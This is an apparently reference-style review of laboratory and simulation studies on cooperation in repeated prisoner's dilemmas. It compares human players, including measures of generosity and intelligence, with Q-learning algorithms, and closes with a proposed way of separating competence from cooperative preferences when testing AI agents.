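The same cooperation rate can come from competence (the ability to see and act on what the incentives reward) or from a preference (valuing the partner's payoff, or cooperation itself, apart from one's own gain). To separate the two, experimenters have measured people's generosity and intelligence, and have replaced the human partner with a machine.

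### Generosity

*Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) compares how 278 people, mostly students from the Boston area, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with how they behaved when they could give money away. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, and the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. After the last repeated game, most participants played a dictator game, in which they could share $6 with a stranger who would take part later and receive nothing else. The stranger could not respond, so giving could not bring a later return. Of those who played, 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

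When cooperation gave the partner only 3 units, the random errors made Always Defect the only equilibrium. In that game, people who had given money cooperated about 16 percentage points more often than people who had given nothing (p = 0.045). In the other three games, where some cooperation was an equilibrium, the difference was 4 points and could be due to chance. Estimates of people's strategies also suggest that those who gave nothing were more likely to play Always Defect in the 3-unit game, but if anything less likely in the others (p = 0.059).

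Generosity therefore seems to matter mainly where self-interest does not support cooperation, but the evidence for this contrast is thin. Only 72 people in three sessions played the game without a cooperative equilibrium, and the two effects differ significantly only if the analysis controls for characteristics such as age and gender. In the other games, the margin of error allows for an effect of up to about 14 points.

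The game without a cooperative equilibrium was also easy to misjudge. Without the errors, its δSPE would have been 0.67 and its risk-dominance threshold, δRD, 0.8, both below 7/8. A player who overlooked how the errors changed the incentives therefore had a good reason to cooperate, and 54% of opening moves were cooperative.

Players' explanations suggest that some misjudged which strategy would earn the most. For each possible outcome of a round, Dreber and colleagues asked players why they had cooperated in the next one. At least three quarters rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the partner. Even in the game without a cooperative equilibrium, players who gave more weight to long-run points cooperated more, although Always Defect earned more than any cooperative strategy. Explanations given afterwards are weaker evidence than choices, but these explanations fit miscalculation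 better than kindness.

Defecting could also be a mistake. When cooperation gave the partner 8 units, an estimated 23% of people always defected. Always defecting earned 21 units on average, while the most profitable strategy, retaliating only after two defections in a row, earned 30.

A fixed amount of concern for the partner does not explain play across all four games. If people valued each unit for the partner at 0.22 of a unit for themselves, that would explain their behavior fairly well where cooperation was not an equilibrium. But in the game with the highest benefit, the same weight would make it best to cooperate unconditionally or to retaliate only after three defections in a row, and few people did either. A dislike of unequal outcomes explains play no better. It favors Always Defect in the first game and, in the others, Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which hardly anyone used.

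### Sorting people by how they respond to cooperation

Social preferences could strongly affect how much groups cooperate even if they correlate only weakly with how much individuals do. Someone who wants to cooperate only with cooperators may give up after meeting several defectors, and a selfish person among cooperators may find it profitable to cooperate too. *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* (Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi, 2025) therefore controlled who played with whom.

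The experiment involved 1,074 students in Cologne and Bonn, who began with a single round in which one player moved after seeing the other's choice. If the first player cooperated, the second earned €15 by cooperating and €25 by defecting. The 44% who returned cooperation were classed as prosocial and the rest as selfish. In most sessions, the students then played 20 supergames in groups of about ten, made up of only prosocial players, only selfish players or a mix.

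The payoffs correspond to g = ℓ = 2, so δSPE was 0.67 and δRD was 0.8. A player is prosocial in this sense if they prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Two prosocial players who know this about each other can therefore cooperate in equilibrium at any δ. The table shows the percentage of people who cooperated in round 1, averaged over all supergames.

| δ | Players knew the group's composition | Prosocial groups | Mixed groups | Selfish groups |
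|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | yes | 72 | 35 | 18 |
| 0.6 | no | 68 | 46 | 22 |
| 0.8 | yes | 85 | 67 | 40 |

Below the equilibrium threshold, prosocial groups cooperated four times as often as selfish groups. The gap was almost as large when no player knew how the groups had been formed, so announcing this to players was not responsible for it. The gap also persisted in a version with 40 supergames, where prosocial groups cooperated 61% of the time in the second half and selfish groups 22%.

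These results suggest that players in ordinary experiments may value cooperation for its own sake even if they stop cooperating. In mixed groups, where about half the members were prosocial, cooperation began at 47% and averaged 29% over the last ten supergames. Dal Bó and Fréchette's students stopped cooperating in the game where cooperation was not an equilibrium, but many of them may have valued cooperation on the condition that others cooperated too, and then become discouraged.

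Raising δ from 0.6 to 0.8 increased cooperation by 22 points in selfish groups and by 13 points in prosocial groups, though the 13-point increase could be due to chance. Selfish groups thus responded clearly to the incentives. Prosocial groups cooperated at a high rate on both sides of the threshold, so their cooperation had less room to increase.

The sorting classed people as prosocial by their choice in a prisoner's dilemma, which could reflect a norm of returning favors more than concern for the partner's earnings. Kölle and colleagues found some support for this in another task, where people placed 50 balls in two urns and were told to use the one that paid less. Prosocial people put an average of 23 balls in that urn and selfish people 15, although following the rule benefited nobody. Dictator games instead measure giving to a stranger, which may be another reason they predict cooperation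 poorly.

### Intelligence

If cooperation above the threshold takes calculation, people who are better at calculating should cooperate more there. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) formed groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. In the long run, the more intelligent groups cooperated much more. The effect was strong in games where players had to weigh a short-run gain against long-run losses. Duffy and colleagues note that the more intelligent players also made fewer mistakes and earned more.

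Intelligence and kindness seem to be largely separate traits, and each can raise cooperation in a group. In Kölle and colleagues' data, prosocial participants solved an average of 4.43 out of ten reasoning puzzles, and selfish participants solved 4.49.

Competence does not always lead to cooperation, because it also affects what players expect of each other. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that people cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they had information about each other's intelligence. The more intelligent players had less trust in partners who were less able. A player who understands the game perfectly may still defect because they doubt that their partner understands it.

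### A machine with a known strategy

Duffy and colleagues' experiment with a Grim robot removed this doubt and most of the reasons for kindness. In it, 100 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, played 24 supergames, four at each of six values of δ (0.1, 0.25, 0.33, 0.4, 0.67 and 0.7). A player earned 75 points a round from mutual cooperation, 120 from defecting while the robot cooperated, and 30 from mutual defection. Against Grim, these payoffs make it best to cooperate in every round if δ is above 0.5 and to defect in every round if it is below, so the game becomes an individual decision with one correct answer. Participants had to pass a quiz on how the robot worked, and in each round the screen showed them the robot's move before they chose their own.

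The best policy was to cooperate throughout the eight supergames above the threshold and defect throughout the other 16. Only two people followed it completely. Two others always cooperated, and one always defected. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, so people responded strongly to the incentives, though not exactly as the best policy required. Based on the reported averages, people cooperated in the first round of about 77% of supergames above the threshold and 34% of those below it.

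People cooperated in a third of their opening moves when δ was below the threshold, even though cooperating benefited no other person and they knew the opponent's strategy. So unprofitable cooperation is weak evidence of kindness unless we can rule out mistakes. The experiment may have encouraged mistakes, because δ changed from one supergame to the next and people played each value only four times.

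People made more mistakes when those mistakes lost them fewer points. Cooperating throughout earns 40 points less on average than defecting throughout at δ = 0.1, but only 15 less at δ = 0.4. In a regression covering all rounds, people were 47 percentage points more likely to cooperate at δ = 0.4 than at δ = 0.1, although both values are below the threshold. Raising δ from 0.4 to 0.67, which is above the threshold, added only about 19 percentage points. In games between people, differences in kindness or in beliefs about partners could explain a gradual rise like this. Here, imperfect calculation seems to have been enough to produce it.

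People also failed to carry out a consistent plan. After round 1, they cooperated 12.6 times on average, while the best policy required 18. One likely reason is "sniping", Duffy and colleagues' term for trying to guess the last round and defect in it. A correct guess earns 120 points and avoids the punishment, but with a constant δ players cannot know which round will be last. A stranger error was to cooperate after defecting, which is useless against Grim. Just over half of the participants did this at least once, and 24% did it in three or more of the 17 supergames that lasted long enough to allow it.

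Sniping makes mistakes harder to study in games between people. Proto and colleagues counted defection straight after mutual cooperation as an error, but Duffy and colleagues suggest that players who do this may be trying to guess the final round. In their experiment, most of the frequent snipers rarely or never made the error of cooperating after a defection.

Before playing, participants answered seven questions from a test of cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer before giving it. Each additional correct answer was associated with about 26 more points, on an average total of 3,835. High scorers on the test cooperated about as often as others overall, but less often after having defected. They also responded more strongly to δ, so their competence showed in how much their cooperation differed between games.

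Among people who scored 4 or lower, those who described themselves as patient still cooperated more, even though their own patience had no bearing on the payoffs. Duffy and colleagues explain this with a model in which people combine a default attitude to cooperation with an estimate of what it is worth in the current game. The noisier the estimate, the more they rely on the default. On this view, people can bring a cooperative habit from ordinary life into a game where it does not benefit them, without caring about the opponent. People who described themselves as altruistic did not cooperate more with the robot.

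### People, imitators and profit maximizers

Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, separated the effect of playing a machine from the effect of what the machine does. They recruited 1,847 people online, each of whom played ten supergames against one of three types of opponent:

- other people;
- an imitator, an algorithm that chose its moves by sampling from the choices real players had made in similar situations;
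- an optimizer, an algorithm that had learned to maximize its own earnings against the imitator.

Participants knew which type they faced. The payoffs correspond to g = 0.6 and ℓ = 0.8, so δSPE was 0.375 and δRD was 0.58. Mutual cooperation was an equilibrium at all three values of δ, but risk dominant only at the highest. The table shows the percentage of people who cooperated in round 1, taken from the paper's regressions and excluding the first three supergames.

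| δ | Against people | Against the imitator | Against the optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 41 | 26 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 53 | 30 | 8 |
| 0.85 | 77 | 65 | 57 |

People cooperated with the imitator 11 to 23 points less than with other people, although it played much as people did. Kindness could explain the difference, because a machine's earnings benefit nobody. The instructions did not mention what happened to the money, but Blonski and colleagues say that participants usually assume no person receives it. Distrust of machines could also explain the difference, if people expected the imitator to cooperate less than a person would even though they knew it copied human choices.

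Cooperation fell further against the optimizer when δ was below δRD. In those games the optimizer always opened with defection, and people learned to do the same. At δ = 0.85, the optimizer always opened with cooperation.

The risk-dominance threshold predicted human behavior best when people played against a machine whose opening moves followed the threshold exactly. Cooperation was 48 points higher above the threshold than below it, compared with 37 points against the imitator and 29 against people. Part of this improvement came from people adapting to the machine, so removing kindness does not explain all of it.

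Cooperation here also depended on experience. In the first supergame, more than half of the participants opened with cooperation whatever type of opponent they faced. Against the optimizer, cooperation below δRD fell sharply in the second supergame and was close to zero by the tenth. Many people were willing to try cooperating with a machine that they knew was maximizing its own earnings. An opening move in a first supergame may be a default or an experiment, so it is weak evidence of concern for the opponent.

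At δ = 0.85, only 57% of people opened with cooperation against the optimizer, a machine that always opened with cooperation. People earned 87 points on average against it, while it earned 56. People who played each other earned 70. Some had apparently found that they could exploit the optimizer without losing its cooperation. Defecting where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium therefore does not necessarily mean that a player fails to see the value of cooperation, since it can be a competent response to a tolerant opponent.

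### Games with a known last round

Backward induction rules out cooperation between players who know each other to be self-interested and know which round is the last, so cooperation in such games might seem a clear sign of kindness. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyzes five earlier experiments of this kind, with 340 people in 15 sessions, and reports a new one.

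In the earlier experiments, the length of the game had a large effect on whether people cooperated in the first round. They rarely did so in games of two rounds, and did so at a low and declining rate in games of four. In games of eight or ten rounds, the rate rose with experience. In most of the games, cooperation in the last round was near zero or soon fell to a low level. A person who valued cooperation unconditionally would have no reason to stop in the last round, but someone who wanted only to return cooperation might stop if they expected their partner to defect.

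A common explanation for the effect of length is that people can't reason backwards through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues point out that a longer game also makes cooperation more valuable, while the loss from meeting a defector stays the same. SizeBAD, the confidence in the partner that a player needs before cooperating is worthwhile, takes both into account. In a game of H rounds, two Grim players earn H each on the normalized scale, and the other payoffs in the comparison with Always Defect are the same as in a game with a random ending. This gives

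SizeBAD = ℓ/(H − 1 − g + ℓ).

The value is the same as in a random-ending game that lasts H rounds on average. In the running example with R = 40, it is 0.72 for two rounds and 0.27 for four. Unlike in the random-ending game, Grim is not an equilibrium strategy when the length is fixed, because a Grim player would do better to defect in the last round.

The new experiment included two games that differed in length but had the same value of cooperation by this measure. Players cooperated in the first round at similar rates in both games throughout the experiment. In the earlier data, the value of cooperation also helped predict opening moves after adjusting for length. Players' willingness to start cooperating seems to depend on much the same considerations whether or not cooperation is an equilibrium, which is hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on limited foresight.

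Experience had two opposite effects. At first, people switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. They gradually learned what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates until a certain round, as long as the partner does too, and then defects for the rest of the game. This reduced early defections and made cooperation appear to grow. Once most people played this way, the first defection came earlier in the game, as backward induction suggests it should. The balance between these two effects explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether people learn to cooperate or to defect in these games. The move toward earlier defection can be slow, and in simulations based on a learning model, some cooperation survived long experience in the games that favored it most.

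We would expect selfish players who want to appear cooperative to use threshold strategies. In the ten-round game with R = 40, suppose that some partners always play Tit-for-Tat and the rest always defect. A selfish player could cooperate through round 9 and defect in round 10, switching to defection sooner if the partner defects. Compared with always defecting, this plan gains 135 points against Tit-for-Tat and loses 13 against a defector, so it is worthwhile if at least 9% of partners play Tit-for-Tat. Other selfish players can make the same calculation and will also cooperate at first, which makes early cooperation even more attractive. In Kreps and colleagues' explanation, a few people who really reciprocate, or just a belief that they exist, can in this way lead everyone else to imitate them.

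Calculating and kind players differ most in the last round, when a reputation has no further use. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens, described by Kölle and colleagues, people made one choice in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. They cooperated much less in the last round, which suggests that most of their cooperation had been strategic.

Random endings prevent this kind of imitation when δ is low enough. With R = 32 and two fixed rounds, a selfish player who is certain that the partner plays Tit-for-Tat earns 82 points by cooperating and then defecting, and 75 by defecting twice. With a random ending and δ = 0.5, the game also lasts two rounds on average, but the player does not know which round will be the last. Defecting in every round is then the best strategy, with an expected 75 points. Since a selfish player can't gain by cooperating to keep a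 Tit-for-Tat partner cooperating, kindness and error are much more likely explanations for cooperation in this game than in one with a known end.

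## Learning algorithms that have no social preferences

Gifts to strangers and choices in one-shot games are indirect evidence of what people value, but a programmer chooses what a learning algorithm is rewarded for. If the only reward is the algorithm's own points, neither kindness nor hostility can explain how it plays. Economists have therefore had one such algorithm, Q-learning, play many of the games that people have played in the laboratory.

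### How Q-learning works

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, keeps a table of estimates. In the simplest version for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the algorithm remembers only the previous round, so there are four states: both players cooperated, both defected, only the algorithm cooperated, or only its partner did. The algorithm can cooperate or defect in each state, which gives the table eight entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted payoff from taking action a in state s and then choosing the action with the highest estimate in every later round.

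After each round the algorithm updates the entry for the state it was in and the action it took:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′)].

Here π is the payoff it has just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′) is the higher of the two estimates for that state. The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets.

Suppose that R = 40, δ = 0.75 and α = 0.15, that both players defected in the last round, and that the algorithm's estimate for cooperating in that state is 100. The algorithm and its partner both cooperate, and the algorithm earns 40. If its best estimate for the state after mutual cooperation is 120, the term in brackets is 40 + 0.75 × 120 = 130, and the entry rises from 100 to 104.5. If the partner had defected instead, the algorithm would have earned 12. With a best estimate of 100 for the resulting state, the entry would have fallen to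 98.05.

The learning rule does not include the partner's payoff. The partner's moves affect learning only through the algorithm's own payoff and the next state. The algorithm is not given the payoff matrix and does not model the partner's strategy.

The algorithm usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but with probability ε it picks an action at random, which is known as exploration. Without exploration, it might never learn that an action with a low estimate has become profitable. Programmers often make ε decline over time, so the algorithm chooses almost at random early on and almost never explores later.

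Q-learning reliably finds the best policy when its environment follows fixed rules, but a partner who is also learning breaks this condition. Researchers mostly study such cases with simulations, though there is some theory. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that, under broad conditions, two Q-learners will learn Win-Stay-Lose-Shift instead of Always Defect.

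### People and algorithms in the same twelve games

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used the payoffs of the running example, with R at 32, 40 or 48, and four values of δ. Two algorithms with one round of memory played each other in one uninterrupted game. Training ended once the best action in every state had stayed the same for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in all. Kasberger and colleagues then switched off learning and exploration and recorded another 1,000 rounds. They ran this whole procedure 1,000 times for each game, with new algorithms each time.

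The human data for eight of the games came from earlier experiments, including those of Dal Bó and Fréchette and of Ghidoni and Suetens. Nobody had run the other four, in which R is 40 or 48 and δ is 0.9 or 0.95, so 240 people recruited in Düsseldorf and Potsdam played them. They played up to 15 supergames, with partners drawn at random from groups of ten, and earned €22.54 on average.

The table gives the percentage of all moves that were cooperative. In the standard setting, random exploration alone should try each entry in the algorithm's own table about 20 times. The last column is for algorithms that explore enough to try each entry about 1,000 times. Its figures were calculated from the gaps between people and algorithms that the paper reports.

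| δ | R | SizeBAD | People | Algorithms | Algorithms, more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not an equilibrium** | | | | | |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1 | 8.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **An equilibrium, not risk dominant** | | | | | |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 18.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.72 | 20.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **An equilibrium and risk dominant** | | | | | |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 45.13 | 2.75 | 0.00 |
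| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 59.63 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 0.22 | 36.42 | 8.97 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 68.15 | 31.07 | 27.00 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 0.10 | 51.62 | 37.77 | 7.60 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 0.09 | 79.73 | 39.12 | 19.50 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 0.06 | 88.91 | 66.05 | 81.45 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.05 | 82.51 | 55.35 | 84.70 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 0.03 | 87.84 | 60.03 | 91.35 |

People cooperated more than the standard algorithms in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In the four new games, people cooperated in 68% to 73% of their choices in the first supergame and in 86% to 99% in the last.

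The algorithms never cooperated in the three games where cooperation is not risk dominant. In the other nine, SizeBAD predicts the ranking of their cooperation rates almost perfectly. The algorithms have no beliefs, so SizeBAD can't be measuring their confidence in a partner. Repeating actions that have earned high payoffs may be enough to produce this pattern, as in Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model of human learning. An AI agent could therefore respond to risk dominance without reasoning about its partner.

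### Defection without hostility

In the game where cooperation is not an equilibrium, trained algorithms cooperated 0% of the time and people about 8%. This difference is not a reliable measure of human kindness, because the human figure covers every supergame, including those in which people were still learning, while the algorithms' figure comes from after training. The algorithms also cooperated in this game early in training, when their moves were almost random.

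The results are more surprising in the game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where cooperation is risk dominant. People cooperated about 60% of the time, but the algorithms cooperated only 0.35% of the time. Nearly all the algorithms earned 25 points a round when they could have earned 40. Someone who saw only their moves might think they were hostile or spiteful, but they were not rewarded for a partner's losses.

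The early rounds suggest how this happens. Against a partner who moves at random, cooperating earns 26 points a round on average and defecting earns 37.5, so both algorithms shift toward defection. Once the partner mostly defects, cooperating earns 12 and defecting 25, so an algorithm does worse if it alone tries cooperating. Because Always Defect is the best reply to itself, each algorithm ends up with a best reply to the other, but the pair fails to find the better equilibrium.

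Changing the algorithm did not raise cooperation much. In this game, the cooperation rate was still only 2% with two rounds of memory and 0.5% with three. It was between 0.25% and 0.5% with five other ways of setting the initial estimates.

Q-learners can also make the opposite mistake and cooperate when cooperation is not an equilibrium. Kasberger and colleagues note that Q-learners with no memory sometimes cooperate, even though they cannot punish defection and mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza traced this kind of cooperation to a coupling between the two algorithms' tables of estimates, which makes both algorithms switch to cooperation at the same time. Selfish agents can therefore cooperate because of how they learn, even when the incentives do not support cooperation.

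A programmer can also build in a tendency to cooperate. In *Learned Collusion*, Compte (2023) studied Q-learners whose decision rule may favor one action, such as cooperation, more than their estimates justify, and looked for biases that would be stable in equilibrium. Such an agent might appear to value cooperation for its own sake, even though it learns only from its own rewards.

### The strategies that algorithms learn

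A Q-learner's table gives its move in every state, so Kasberger and colleagues could read its strategy directly. They also used the method researchers use to estimate people's strategies, and got nearly the same share for each strategy. The next table shows the percentage of algorithms that learned each strategy in the five games where the standard algorithms cooperated most, apart from the one with R = 32.

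| δ | R | Always Defect | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | Win-Shift-Lose-Shift | Tit-for-Tat | Always Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 48 | 47 | 4 | 38 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 43 | 18 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 3 | 15 | 56 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 23 | 18 | 9 | 19 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 3 | 10 | 64 | 6 | 7 |

People in the four new games played very differently from the learning algorithms. Variants of Tit-for-Tat and Grim made up 83% to 95% of their estimated strategies, and none of the players seem to have used Win-Stay-Lose-Shift.

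Win-Shift-Lose-Shift cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two algorithms that use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. In the main table, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 with R = 48 unexpectedly lowered cooperation from 66% to 60%, because more algorithms learned this cycle.

The cycle is never an equilibrium. Suppose R = 48 and both players have just defected, so both are due to cooperate. A player who defects instead earns 50 rather than 48. Both players defect in the next round either way, and then the cycle resumes. The deviation therefore gains 2 points and does not reduce later payoffs, whatever the value of δ.

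Algorithms can miss this gain because one of their estimates is out of date. They typically start by defecting in every state. If an algorithm's estimate for defecting after mutual defection drops below its estimate for cooperating, it tries cooperation. If its partner does so at about the same time, both earn R, and the higher payoff reinforces the switch. The pair then rarely reaches the state in which one has just exploited the other, so the estimate for that state may date from when the partner always defected. With R = 48 and δ = 0.95, that state is actually worth about 724 points, the same as the state after mutual cooperation. If an algorithm's estimate for it is even 2.2 points lower than its estimate for the state after mutual cooperation, defecting looks worse than cooperating and the cycle continues.

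### Exploration and changing partners

More exploration keeps such estimates up to date. In the four games where R is at least 40 and δ at least 0.9, it made Win-Stay-Lose-Shift the most common strategy and the cycle less common. Across all the games, cooperation rose only in the three most favorable, to between 81% and 91%, which is close to or slightly above the human rates. In the others it fell, or stayed at zero.

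With R = 32, δ = 0.95 and more exploration, 92% of algorithms always defected. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is not an equilibrium in this game, because a single round of punishment is too mild to deter defection. Kasberger and colleagues regard it as one, and therefore find the high rate of defection notable. Grim could sustain cooperation, but the algorithms hardly ever learned it. This may be partly because a single exploratory defection traps two Grim players in mutual defection, and an uninterrupted game never restarts.

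People in laboratories change partners after each supergame, so comparisons with algorithms may depend on the matching. When Kasberger and colleagues divided the algorithms' play into supergames but kept the same pairs, cooperation rates hardly changed. When they rematched algorithms at random within groups of ten, as in their human sessions, cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. The cycling strategy disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from Grim and similar strategies. Training also took longer in these groups, which may explain part of the change.

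A cooperation rate for Q-learning thus means little without the training details. In the game with R = 40 and δ = 0.9, the rate was 39% in the standard setting, about 16% with a learning rate of 0.05, and 3% when exploration never fell below one move in 20. The finding that people cooperate more than Q-learning depends less on these details. Kasberger and colleagues tried 25 combinations of learning rate and exploration with each of three memory lengths, and in every case people cooperated more than the algorithm in over three quarters of the games.

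### Whether the same games favor cooperation

Even if algorithms cooperate less than people, the same changes to a game might make both cooperate more. Schaefer (2022) tested this in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data. He simulated pairs of Q-learners in 150,000 combinations of game and learning settings, then matched each of the 24 human treatments where cooperation is an equilibrium to the 100 most similar simulated settings. Across the treatments, the share of algorithm pairs with cooperative strategies correlated above 0.8 with the share of people who cooperated in the first round of their seventh supergame.

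Such a correlation can hold even when people and algorithms cooperate at very different rates. In Kasberger and colleagues' twelve games, the correlation between people and the standard algorithms is 0.87, yet people cooperated 29 percentage points more on average. Schaefer also measured cooperation differently for algorithms than for people. He counted a pair of algorithms as cooperative if it could recover from mutual defection and neither player was exploited more than half the time. That includes pairs that cycle between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but excludes two Grim players, who would cooperate in every round if neither made a mistake.

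Schaefer judged similarity by two indices, so the correlation partly reflects how well those indices predict human cooperation. One is the distance from the equilibrium threshold. The other treats the choice between Grim and Always Defect as a ball on a hill whose peak is at SizeBAD, and compares how far the ball would drop on the cooperative side and on the defecting side. If B stands for SizeBAD, his formulas simplify to a ratio of

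(1 − B)³(1 + B) / [B³(2 − B)].

Apart from a correction for exploration, he predicts cooperation when this ratio is at least δ/(1 − δ). Since the ratio depends only on SizeBAD, the rule amounts to a maximum SizeBAD, which falls from 0.5 at δ = 0.5 to about 0.40 at δ = 0.75 and about 0.31 at δ = 0.9. This rule and ordinary risk dominance make different predictions for only one of the human treatments. Fewer than half of the people in that treatment cooperated, as Schaefer's rule predicts, but one treatment is very little evidence.

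The March 2023 version of Boczoń and colleagues' *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* reports a closer match between algorithms and people. Pricing algorithms of this type reproduced the direction and size of both the pooled two-player results and the paper's own results for larger groups. The paper proposes using algorithms to predict how people would play games that nobody has yet run. In later work by three of the same authors, which Kasberger and colleagues describe, Q-learners also cooperated less when SizeBAD was larger. Those agents had two internal states instead of a memory of past moves, and they cooperated more when they updated only the entry for the action they had taken. Such design choices affect how much algorithms cooperate, so algorithms that match human levels in one design may not match them in another.

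The effect of incentives varies less across these studies than the level of cooperation does, but it does not extend to every kind of algorithm. Kasberger and colleagues also tested a language model in the 2023 version of *Algorithmic Cooperation*, and the model's cooperation barely changed with R or δ.

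## What cooperation rates across games can show about an AI agent

An agent whose cooperation barely changes with the incentives may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may have overlooked the incentives. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, distinguish terminal reasons for cooperating, where an agent values another agent's success for its own sake, from instrumental ones, where it expects cooperation to serve its own goals. These reasons lead to different behavior when an agent's rewards conflict with those of a copy of itself. An agent that helps the copy out of concern for the group should keep helping, while one that helps because copies share its goals should stop.

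Because both reasons can lead to the same choice, Perrault and Wilder recommend creating situations in which they would lead to different ones. One of their designs changes how useful cooperation is to the agent while keeping the partner the same, for instance by telling the agent whether future partners will learn what it did. If nothing else changes, any difference in behavior comes from instrumental reasoning. Raising the continuation probability δ is one such change, and the human experiments indicate the values of δ at which raising it should have the most effect.

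This suggests measuring an agent's cooperation rate in all three classes of game and reporting a level and a rise. The level is the rate where cooperation is not an equilibrium. The rise is the increase from that rate to the rate where cooperation is both an equilibrium and risk dominant. The thresholds come from the economic literature, and the underlying design comes from Perrault and Wilder. Interpreting the level and the rise separately, and pairing each rival explanation with a control, is this reference's own synthesis. A sensible first trial would use agents whose goals the researchers set, such as learning algorithms rewarded partly for their partner's points.

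### The level and the rise

The cooperation rates in this table are invented.

| Pattern | Not an equilibrium (%) | An equilibrium, not risk dominant (%) | An equilibrium and risk dominant (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 5 | 15 | 85 | 80 |
| High throughout | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Low throughout | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| High throughout, with a rise | 60 | 70 | 95 | 35 |

The first agent behaves like a competent player who cares mainly about its own points. Its choices show that it responds to the incentives, but not how it does so. Q-learners choose similarly without modeling their partner.

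The second agent may have a strong preference for cooperating, or it may be applying a fixed rule regardless of the game. Its rate could also rise by only 10 points at most. Adding games with a larger temptation or a lower δ would show whether it ever cooperates less.

Low cooperation in every game could come from short-sightedness, distrust of the partner or a wish to see the partner do badly. It could also come from a recording error. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* reports that a length limit left 78% of one model's answers empty in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that the software recorded each empty answer as a defection.

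The fourth pattern looks like a cooperative preference combined with some competence, but poor calculation can produce it too. In Duffy and colleagues' model of defaults and noisy estimates, let d be a player's default attitude to cooperation, π the true gain from cooperating in the current game, σ the noise in the player's estimate of π, and σₚ how far the player expects games to differ from the default. The chance of cooperating is

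Φ([π + d × σ²/σₚ²]/σ).

Suppose two players have the same mildly cooperative default, d = 0.5, and σₚ = 1, and differ only in how noisily they estimate the gain. They play one game where defecting is better (π = −1) and another where cooperating is better (π = 1). The player with little noise (σ = 0.5) cooperates 4% of the time in the first game and 99% in the second. The player with a lot of noise (σ = 2) cooperates 69% and 93% of the time. The noisier player seems far more attached to cooperation only because its worse estimates make it rely more on its default.

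Researchers should therefore examine the rise in cooperation before its level. If the rise is small, the level may reflect a default that the agent would abandon if it understood the game better. A high level of cooperation is more convincing evidence of a preference when the agent has shown, in the same games or in a separate test, that it can work out which choice earns more.

### How concern for the partner changes the threshold

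Suppose an agent can calculate perfectly and values a point for its partner at α points of its own. With R = 32, mutual cooperation is then worth 32 + 32α to it, mutual defection 25 + 25α, and defecting on a cooperator 50 + 12α. Putting these values into the formula for the equilibrium threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), gives

δSPE = (18 − 20α)/(25 − 13α).

At δ = 0.5, mutual cooperation becomes sustainable once α exceeds about 0.41. Both players need this much concern for each other, unless the agent already knows that its partner plays Grim. Theorists had shown by 1988 that concern for the other player lowers the δ needed to sustain cooperation, as Duffy and colleagues note. Such concern also lowers the risk-dominance threshold.

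| α | R = 32: δSPE | R = 32: δRD | R = 40: δSPE | R = 40: δRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with α = 0.2 still has no reason to cooperate in the game with R = 32 and δ = 0.5, so a low cooperation rate there doesn't rule out moderate concern for the partner. That concern would show in the middle class of games, where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant. In the two games of this class in the running example, cooperation becomes risk dominant when both players have α = 0.2. Unusually high cooperation in these games could be a sign of such concern, although an agent that was optimistic about its partner would behave the same way.

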